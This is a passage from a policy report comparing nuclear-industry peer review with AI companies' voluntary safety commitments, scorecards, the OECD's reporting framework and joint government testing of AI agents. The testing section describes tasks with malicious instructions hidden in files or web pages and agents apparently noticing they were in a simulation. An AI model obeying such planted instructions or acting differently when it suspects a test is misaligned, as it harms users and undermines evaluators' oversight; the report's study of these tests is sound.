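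INPO knew the plant had a serious discipline problem, but not how bad it was. In December 1987, after some resistance, the company let an INPO manager read its interviews with staff. Witnesses described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others when operators played video games or had rubber-band fights. Some of this may have been happening when INPO raised the plant's grade in October 1986. Operators presumably behaved better in front of a visiting team than in front of the General Electric engineers, who worked alongside them on every shift.

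The dispute continued after the shutdown. INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery, but the company sent the NRC its first recovery plan without properly consulting them. In the plan, the company mostly blamed the operators, while INPO, the panel and the NRC all thought the corporate office was at fault. After another evaluation, in September 1987, the plant got a second rating of 5. When INPO's team presented its findings on the corporate office in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why the team was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

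Pate then bypassed the executives and wrote to the directors that nobody at head office had been held to account. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs, and other companies concluded that INPO had real power.

But INPO needed more than peer pressure to get this result. Its private criticism had failed, and the executives left only after INPO had involved people with authority over them or their money, when the plant was already closed. Peach Bottom received its first 5 more than a year before the NRC closed it, so the grade had less force than the oil spill commission suggests when it writes that a 5 triggers a shutdown. Secrecy did help INPO in one way, because Pate could threaten to tell more people.

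### Davis-Besse: when everyone missed the fault

INPO saw the problem at Peach Bottom early but could not get the company to fix it, whereas at Davis-Besse nobody recognised the problem in time. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped to one side. Beside it they found a cavity with an area of 20 to 30 square inches. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure inside the reactor. The lining was not designed to do this, and if it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water.

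The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) concluded that the damage to the reactor's lid was preventable. Staff had found acid deposits on the lid when they refuelled the reactor in 1996, 1998 and 2000. In 2000, they stopped cleaning before removing all the deposits, partly to stay on schedule. In 1998, acid had completely dissolved a nut on a valve elsewhere in the plant. The company had also cut its engineering spending by almost 60% in ten years, after inflation. Its internal auditors had not looked at the lid when they praised how it was cleaned.

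Outside reviewers did little better. Some noted the plant's long history of leaks and the damaged valve but did not connect these signs. The task force does not name the reviewers, but if INPO kept to its usual schedule, its teams visited several times while the deposits were building up.

Peer reviewers were badly placed to catch this fault because most of the industry shared the mistaken belief behind it. Engineers expected the acid on a hot reactor lid to dry into harmless crystals. In 1993, groups representing the owners of such reactors concluded that routine inspections would reveal any leak long before it did serious damage. The NRC agreed without checking several of their assumptions. An engineer visiting from another plant would probably have found the deposits familiar. Peers are good at noticing when a plant falls below the industry's normal practice, but they are much less likely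 to notice that the practice itself is wrong.

The most important warning for AI companies may be that reviewers from the same industry can miss the same problems. AI companies' safety researchers read the same papers, use similar tests and often move between companies. If the usual tests fail to detect a dangerous ability in a model, a reviewer from a rival company will probably miss it too.

The regulator was not a dependable safeguard either. The NRC had prepared an order to close Davis-Besse by the end of 2001 so that inspectors could look for cracks, but it accepted the operator's case for running the plant until mid-February 2002. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the operator had dealt with the organisational problems behind the incident.

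### Did the reviews make plants safer?

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s, with far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. Rees regards the change as a surprising success for self-regulation, and the oil spill commission concluded that INPO appears to have helped.

It is difficult to say how much INPO's reviews improved safety. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC was also inspecting the same plants, and companies earned more when their reactors ran more. Running time is also an imperfect measure of safety. Davis-Besse kept generating electricity while its reactor lid corroded, and an NRC task force found that the company had put too much emphasis on production.

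There is stronger evidence that INPO changed companies' behavior. Executives answered its calls, lent staff to struggling competitors and accepted criticism they could have refused to hear. Few of the governments in the OECD's reviews have done as much.

### How far AI companies resemble power companies

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons for AI from nuclear power and four from aviation. It concludes that voluntary, industry-led safety measures can play an important part in governing frontier AI, because the companies have the expertise and the money. It makes five recommendations to industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies set up, and two to national regulators.

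The argument about expertise is convincing because governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, just as the NRC struggled to match the power industry's. A body like INPO could pay enough to hire the experts it needs. AI companies also share a reputation to some extent. If one company's model helped someone cause a catastrophe, voters would probably demand restrictions on all of them.

But a typical American utility in 1979 had a regional monopoly, so a company in Michigan lost no customers by teaching one in Pennsylvania how to run a reactor. An AI company could lose business to a rival it helped, and might even gain from that rival's smaller failures, such as a leak of customers' data, if the customers switched to its own model. Only a very large accident would clearly hurt every company, and executives may not think about such accidents often enough to change what they do this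 quarter. Meetings between competitors can also raise problems under competition law.

Aviation is a useful check on this argument because airlines and aircraft manufacturers compete fiercely. Major airline accidents still fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although there were at least ten times as many flights. The industry worked so closely with the Federal Aviation Administration that manufacturers' own engineers could approve some technical data on the agency's behalf. That kind of delegation later drew severe criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Competition therefore does not rule out cooperation on safety. But an airline's customers are also the most likely victims of a crash, and they can stop flying if they are frightened, whereas the worst harms from AI would fall largely on people who are not customers.

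The greater difference is probably that AI has no comparable regulator. Government agencies could ground aircraft or close nuclear plants, but no American agency licenses frontier AI models in this way. Without such a regulator, a shared reputation may also do less to motivate AI companies, because power companies feared one another's accidents largely for what the government might do next. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the academic literature, describes researchers as quite optimistic that domestic AI regulation can build on the nuclear example. But much of what they want to borrow, such as compulsory insurance or a duty on developers to show that risks are below a set threshold, depends on law.

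The oil spill commission found worrying examples of voluntary oversight without a strong regulator. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after banks had failed to prepare for a fall in house prices, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The oil spill commission also warned against letting a lobby group oversee its own industry. The American Petroleum Institute wrote the oil industry's safety standards while campaigning against regulation, and one industry representative said the standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator".

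A regulator also makes secret grades easier for the public to accept. People living near a nuclear plant cannot see its grade, but a public agency can, and may act on it. If AI companies graded one another privately today, outsiders would have to take the companies' word that the grades were honest and that someone had acted on the bad ones. An AI company that quit would also not have to explain itself to a sole insurer, as a power company would.

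## AI companies' safety commitments from 2023 to 2026: what was kept

AI companies made their best-known safety promises to governments in 2023 and 2024, but neither the companies nor the governments appointed anyone to check them. American nuclear operators, by contrast, founded INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island. The White House accord, with its hired auditors, did not come until September 2026. Until then, academics, campaigners and journalists tried to check the promises, mostly using only what the companies chose to publish.

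### The promises to the White House and at Seoul

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The document was three pages long and often vague. In one clause, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", without explaining what that would involve. The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other best models then available.

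In May 2024, sixteen companies signed a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul, and the number later rose to twenty. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats most of the White House list and adds that each company had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

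The table sets out the main promises and how far an outsider could check them.

| Promise | Made in | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangers | 2023, 2024 | Only what the company publishes about the tests |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 2023, 2024 | Whether a forum exists, but rarely what members share |
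| Protect unreleased models against theft | 2023, 2024 | Very little |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2023, 2024 | The terms of the reward scheme |
| Help users recognise AI-made audio and images | 2023, 2024 | The output itself |
| Report what models can and cannot do | 2023, 2024 | Whether a report exists, but not whether it is complete |
| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | 2024 | The document and its date |
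| Stop if risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | 2024 | Almost nothing, unless the company discloses its measurements |

The last promise matters most and is among the hardest to check. Under the Seoul text, companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets, though they should still share these with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They should also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help judge whether they follow their frameworks, so a company could satisfy that clause by saying that no outsider does.

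### How the White House promises scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on the eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the original text. The researchers searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

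OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple scored lowest, with four. The average score was 53%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better suited the first group's existing business. This is likely, because the commitments were written for developers of powerful models, and some later signatories largely did not build models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, had the six highest scores.

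The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the best three (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) scored two out of three. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but with eleven zeros and no full marks the average cannot exceed 21%, so the lower figure must be closer.

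### Why disclosures are a poor guide to conduct

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public. A company with excellent security might sensibly keep quiet about it, and would then score the same as a company with none. The need for secrecy only partly excuses a zero, because for each of the three security indicators, at least one company published enough to meet it, and the others probably could have too.

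The method can also be too generous. The commitment on marking AI-made audio and images had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that made no such models got full marks. Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. A company that describes a good policy gets the point whether or not its staff follow it.

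A company could get a perfect score even if the promise had not changed what it did, because companies had their own reasons to look for dangerous flaws before customers found them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies explain what they did differently because of a commitment.

Some of these problems would shrink if reviewers could visit the companies. INPO's inspectors watch operators handle simulated emergencies, and the OECD's bribery examiners question prosecutors. A reviewer who had spent two days with a company's security staff could judge its security even if the company had published nothing about it, and could report the conclusion without revealing the details. Outsiders currently have to take much on trust. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum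 announced that they had done so, but did not say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident it covered.

### Missing and vague safety frameworks

The Seoul deadline was easier to check, and many companies missed it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that, about nine months after the Paris summit, eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese ones (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the French company Mistral still had none by June 2026.

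These are breaches in the ordinary sense, because the companies promised a particular document by a particular date and did not produce it. Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires signatories to supply a framework to regulators, so it may have one that the public cannot see. That would still not meet its Seoul commitment, which was to publish a framework.

Twelve companies published safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared their common elements without scoring them, which shows what companies typically include but not whether it is good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

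This is a demanding standard for a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and they scored only whether a commitment was present, without assessing its quality or whether the company kept it. More usefully, they found that a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Those commitments would be a reasonable starting point for the agreed standard that a peer review needs, because no member could claim they were impossible.

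The frameworks' vague wording is a more serious obstacle for any reviewer. Companies often write that they "may consider" pausing development, or will act "as appropriate", and they usually don't make clear who makes the final decision. A reviewer cannot show that a company has broken a promise to consider something. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to word their frameworks loosely.

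The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published the newest major scorecard in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Framework published by June 2026 | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for framework, July 2026 |
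|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | No | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not graded | F | F |

The grades depend heavily on who awards them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the experts are prominent advocates who are very worried about advanced AI. The institute also concedes that it cannot verify companies' self-reports. But whether a framework exists is a matter of fact, and the rankings broadly agree with the other studies. Anthropic also came first in Stelling and colleagues' scoring, and Wang and colleagues put it second.

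### Promises that depend on rivals

According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements based on what competitors do, and Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One of the institute's reviewers objected that, for all the developers, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

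Anthropic has documented its changes in the most detail. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon, the company would have to adopt stricter safeguards before going further. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions since then.

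Anthropic relaxed several of its commitments. In October 2024, it extended the maximum interval between full assessments of a model from three months to six, because staff were spending too much time running tests and too little improving them. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger before it reached that level. In May 2025, it decided that its next security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little.

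That may well be right. But Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month it started applying it, so outsiders will wonder whether it could have met the old version. A reviewer with access to the company's security team could have found out.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Under the old version, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" those industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

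Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, because Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory trials gave unclear results and were out of date by the time they finished. Governments had done less than the company had hoped. Some planned safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

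Anthropic retained some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as necessary until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their precautions, and again delay if necessary. Neither promise applies if even one close rival is careless, which is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause.

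Governments once made much the same argument about foreign bribery, and they responded with a binding treaty and regular reviews, neither of which AI companies have. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. Every promise of this kind depends on someone finding out how careful the rivals are, and a peer review could do that even without the power to punish anyone.

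The companies' more recent statements have the same gap. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But all three made their support conditional on competitors in several countries stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute notes that they did not define what would trigger a pause or say who would judge whether the others had stopped.

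### Was Anthropic's rewrite a breach?

Many outsiders thought so, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the new policy recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the old commitments as depending on other companies, and argued that the commitments clearly read as unconditional in the written policy. The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, as the right way to reduce risk, and argued that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

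*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes its authors' initial reaction as "rather negative" but stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

Anthropic revised its policy openly. It had always called the policy a living document, it published the changes with its reasons, and it made them before reaching the levels at which the old pledge would have been hardest to keep. The Seoul text explicitly allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. Z.ai and Mistral, by contrast, did not publish what they had promised.

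The new policy is harder to reconcile with the rest of the Seoul text, which promises not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds and makes no exception for when rivals are careless. If the right to revise an approach includes the right to drop that promise, the promise never bound anyone. Openness also does little for credibility here. A pledge to pause is only useful if it holds when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge because it expected pausing to do too much harm, both to itself and, it argued, to safety in general.

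At the same time, Anthropic introduced requirements to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals, against which it will grade its own progress. Outside review of a risk report is compulsory only when the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a model does not meet the automation condition if AI tools are merely keeping progress from slowing down. This narrower reading may postpone the first compulsory review. Since April, the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to ask for a review sooner.

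### Has naming and shaming worked?

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. There are some signs of this in AI. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in the December 2025 index. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Tegmark has an obvious interest in believing this, and filling in a survey takes little effort. The number of companies that answered also stayed at five in July 2026, although the index had grown from eight companies to nine.

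Meta is a better example. It rose from sixth place to fourth between the two editions after publishing a more detailed framework. But legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, and several other companies updated their frameworks too.

Criticism may also have had some effect on Anthropic. Five weeks after the rewrite, it added that it might consider pausing even when its promises about competitors did not apply, though it described this change as mostly a clarification. Four weeks later, it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. Both changes addressed weaknesses in the February version, but neither restored the old pledge.

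The clearest response came from xAI, and it followed a scandal rather than a bad grade. In May 2025, its chatbot Grok made racially charged statements after someone changed its instructions without authorisation, the second such incident in three months. xAI then published the instructions and promised to update them regularly. Similarly, the reviewers' advice that preceded Britain's Bribery Act had little effect until the BAE scandal.

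There is at least as much evidence that companies can tolerate bad publicity. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of four leading developers had not yet given the British government the access to unreleased models that they had agreed to at a summit six months earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Less than a month later, governments accepted the Seoul promises, again without appointing anyone to check them. Mistral responded to its failing grade by telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls. That objection is fair for some of the indicators, but it does not explain Mistral's missing framework.

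Four companies weakened their pause pledges while outside groups were publishing scores. The institute's reviewers complained that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic kept its C+ and first place. Its nearest competitors had also weakened their pledges, so a customer who wanted a company with a firmer pledge had no obvious alternative.

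## The OECD's reporting framework for AI developers, and what governments have promised

The scorecards on AI companies came from outsiders with no official role. Governments wanted their own check on voluntary AI commitments and asked the OECD to design it. The OECD has long experience of peer review, but it designed a much lighter process than that, in which it sends companies a questionnaire and publishes their answers.

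### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

In May 2023, the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. That October it issued a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-made content. The code also recommends sharing evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities, according to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024).

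The code is a loose standard for a review. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) compared several governments' transparency requirements, including the code's, and found that they "lack specificity". For example, they set no standard for how developers should report their evaluations.

In March 2024, G7 ministers promised to develop ways to monitor whether organisations applied the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and opened the reporting framework in February 2025. The fullest independent study of the framework is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the first 24 reports, a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those involved.

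Any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI may file a report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's AI principles. This excludes organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. The original questionnaire had 39 mostly open questions in seven sections, on subjects such as identifying risks, information security, corporate governance and safety research.

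The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework in May 2026. The new version separates developers of models from companies that build applications on them or only use them. It also combines tick boxes with written answers and adds questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

The OECD publishes every report in full. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true.

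The same rules let the OECD remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. Since staff don't verify the answers, this penalty depends on a journalist or a former employee exposing the problem. But the OECD can also ask for supporting information that it does not publish, a power that real reviewers would need.

### Who has filed

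The first round produced 25 reports. By the end of November 2026, the OECD had listed another 35 for 2026. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI filed that year, but so did the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea.

Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and xAI have never filed a report under the OECD framework, and no Chinese company appears on the list of those that have. Of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have ever filed, and they received the three highest grades. Companies with the least to hide tend to be the ones that report voluntarily, so the framework provides little information about the developers that outsiders worry about most.

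Even a promise to file has proved unreliable. More than 50 organisations pledged at the May launch to complete the new questionnaire, but fewer than half were on the list six months later. Amazon and Mistral were among those missing. Amazon's only report dates from October 2025, although the rules require a new one every 12 months. The missing organisations may still file. The OECD accepts reports at any time and will include those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

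### What the answers reveal

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the first 20 reports. Large technology companies had more advanced ways of evaluating risk, and developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that would trigger extra safeguards. Few organisations had adopted watermarks or other technical tools for marking AI-made content. Several participants said that writing the report had helped their technical, legal and executive teams work out who was responsible for what, a benefit that doesn't depend on outside review.

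Bogen and colleagues were less satisfied with the reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. A third relied heavily on links to other documents, which companies can later change. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. Some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have, and pointed readers to documents they had already published. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the study, so the criticisms are unlikely to come from hostility to the companies.

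The new questionnaire makes answers easier to count. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or use AI agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Twenty of those 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight said they assessed the whole system, including the model and the tools and data an agent can reach.

*Unmitigated?* (2026) points out that version 2.0 of the framework still does not ask which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe its risk management at length without naming a single risk.

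The effort of filing is a weak excuse for the large developers that have not filed. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, the French AI safety centre CeSIA found that 80% of the new questions concern matters that European Union rules also cover. Mistral, for example, could reuse much of the evidence it needs for the EU's code of practice.

### The missing stages of a peer review

The framework covers the start and publication of a peer review, but almost nothing in between. The table compares it with the OECD's reviews of foreign bribery laws.

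| Stage | Bribery review | Hiroshima reporting framework |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | A binding convention | A voluntary code of 11 broad actions |
| Self-report | Long questionnaire | Questionnaire |
| Examiners | Experts from two other countries, with OECD staff | None |
| Visit | Two to four days | None |
| Evidence from outsiders | Companies, campaigners, judges and others | None |
| Discussion among members | Three readings by the full group | None |
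| Findings and recommendations | Adopted without the reviewed country's consent | None for individual organisations |
| Publication | Examiners' report | The organisation's own answers |
| Follow-up | Written answers, with a verdict on each | A new self-report each year |
| Response to failure | Eleven measures, up to a public warning | Removal from the list |

The annual report is the closest thing the framework has to follow-up, and it is more frequent than most government reviews. But organisations receive no recommendations to address in their next report. They can repeat last year's text, and nobody has to say whether their practices improved.

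Most proposed reforms would improve self-reports. Bogen and colleagues want organisations to disclose whether anyone has independently audited parts of their reports, who did so and what they found. They also suggest that governments take good reports into account when they buy AI, which would give companies a financial reason to file. *Unmitigated?* recommends reporting against a fixed list of controls, each tied to a risk, so readers could compare companies.

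Participants have also suggested workshops where the companies could learn from each other, and the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* mentions a possible annual summit. An older proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), goes further by having developers disclose safety-critical information to governments and other developers. This would give the recipients some of the evidence that examiners need, but none of these proposals would appoint examiners to judge a company and return later to see what it had done.

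Participants strongly oppose ranking the reports. They say it could punish honesty and discourage filing. They have an interest in avoiding a bad rank, but Lehtonen raised a similar worry about the OECD's environmental reviews. Their objection doesn't rule out peer review, since the OECD's aid reviewers make recommendations to each country without ranking it against the others.

### What governments have promised

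Governments have been even vaguer about their own duties. The table sets out their main international promises on AI safety.

| Document | Who agreed | Main promises on safety | Specific enough to review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019, updated 2024 | OECD members and others, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore | Fund research, shape policy that supports trustworthy AI, cooperate across borders | Only with more detailed criteria |
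| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU | Identify shared risks, develop policies based on risk, support safety research and testing | Partly: reviewers could check whether a country can test models |
| Trento Declaration, March 2024 | The G7 | Develop ways to monitor use of the Hiroshima code | Yes, and the OECD's framework fulfils it |
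| Seoul Statement of Intent, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | Cooperate on the science of AI safety | Partly: reviewers could look for joint work |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit | Yes, because it names a product and a date |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, without Britain or the United States | Mostly wider access to AI, sustainability and jobs | Barely, on severe risks |

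The governments' promise about thresholds is the most useful test. It was the counterpart to the companies' promise at Seoul and had the same deadline. The Paris statement contained no thresholds for severe risks. A review body would have asked each government what it had proposed and why the work had not led to an agreement, but the governments had not created such a body.

The other promises are mostly to make an effort, and a government can say it supports safety research whether it employs two researchers or two hundred. Reviewers could still assess such a promise if members first agreed on what would fulfil it, such as a staffed testing body with access to models before release. The OECD already publishes an index of countries' progress on its AI principles, which could provide some background. But the principles cover much more than frontier AI, so a country could do well on them without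 being able to test for any dangerous capability.

### Three rounds of joint testing

Governments come closest to mutual checking through their AI institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The institutes formed an international network in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network ran its first joint test that month. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models followed safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

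The third and largest test, published in July 2025, was on AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Every member except the United States took part, although the testers used software that an American government body had written.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or were easy to carry out carelessly. Human annotators judged whether the agent had behaved safely. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%.

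These figures partly measure incompetence. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it could not work its tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed for such practical reasons. A few agents also seemed to realise they were in a simulation, which may have changed their behaviour.

The members learned more about testing than about the models. They also had two AI models judge the same results, and these disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and language. The AI judges were usually too lenient. People also disagreed about, for example, whether it was safe for an agent to send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. If two institutes can reach different verdicts on the same transcript, a government could easily dispute a reviewer's claim that its tests were inadequate.

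Britain led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two further models on two sets of security puzzles, one with 40 tasks and the other with 79. They started from identical settings and then varied them. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate more than anything else they changed. Doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt made almost no difference. Faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

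None of this was a review of governments or companies. The institutes did not examine each other's policies, and the report does not name the models, so readers cannot hold a developer to the results. In one small part that resembled peer review, Australia, Japan and South Korea checked the judgements that Singapore's annotators had made on the English tasks. Checking an institute's whole testing programme in the same way would be a modest step, and the members already have the staff to do it.

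### A network without "safety" in its name

In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to a new focus on the science of measuring AI, which it said would build public trust and help people adopt the technology.

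The United States takes part in the network for a different purpose, to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for American interests there, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Governments also pursue their interests in the OECD's reviews, but those reviews start from a standard that all the members have accepted. Members who want different things from a network will probably find it easier to agree on how to measure a model than on what a government should do about the result.

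The new name changed the network's work less than it might seem, since the joint tests had already concentrated on methods. In February 2026, the members published a list of points on which they agree, including that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) followed in July with detailed guidance. Shared methods like these would give reviewers a firmer standard than anything in the Bletchley or Seoul texts. But UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* acknowledges that the members have not settled how much evaluators should disclose when their methods could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. Reviewers would need access to that kind of evidence.

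## AI companies testing each other's models, and outside evaluators

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Both companies published their results on 27 August and named the models they tested, unlike the government institutes in their joint tests.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

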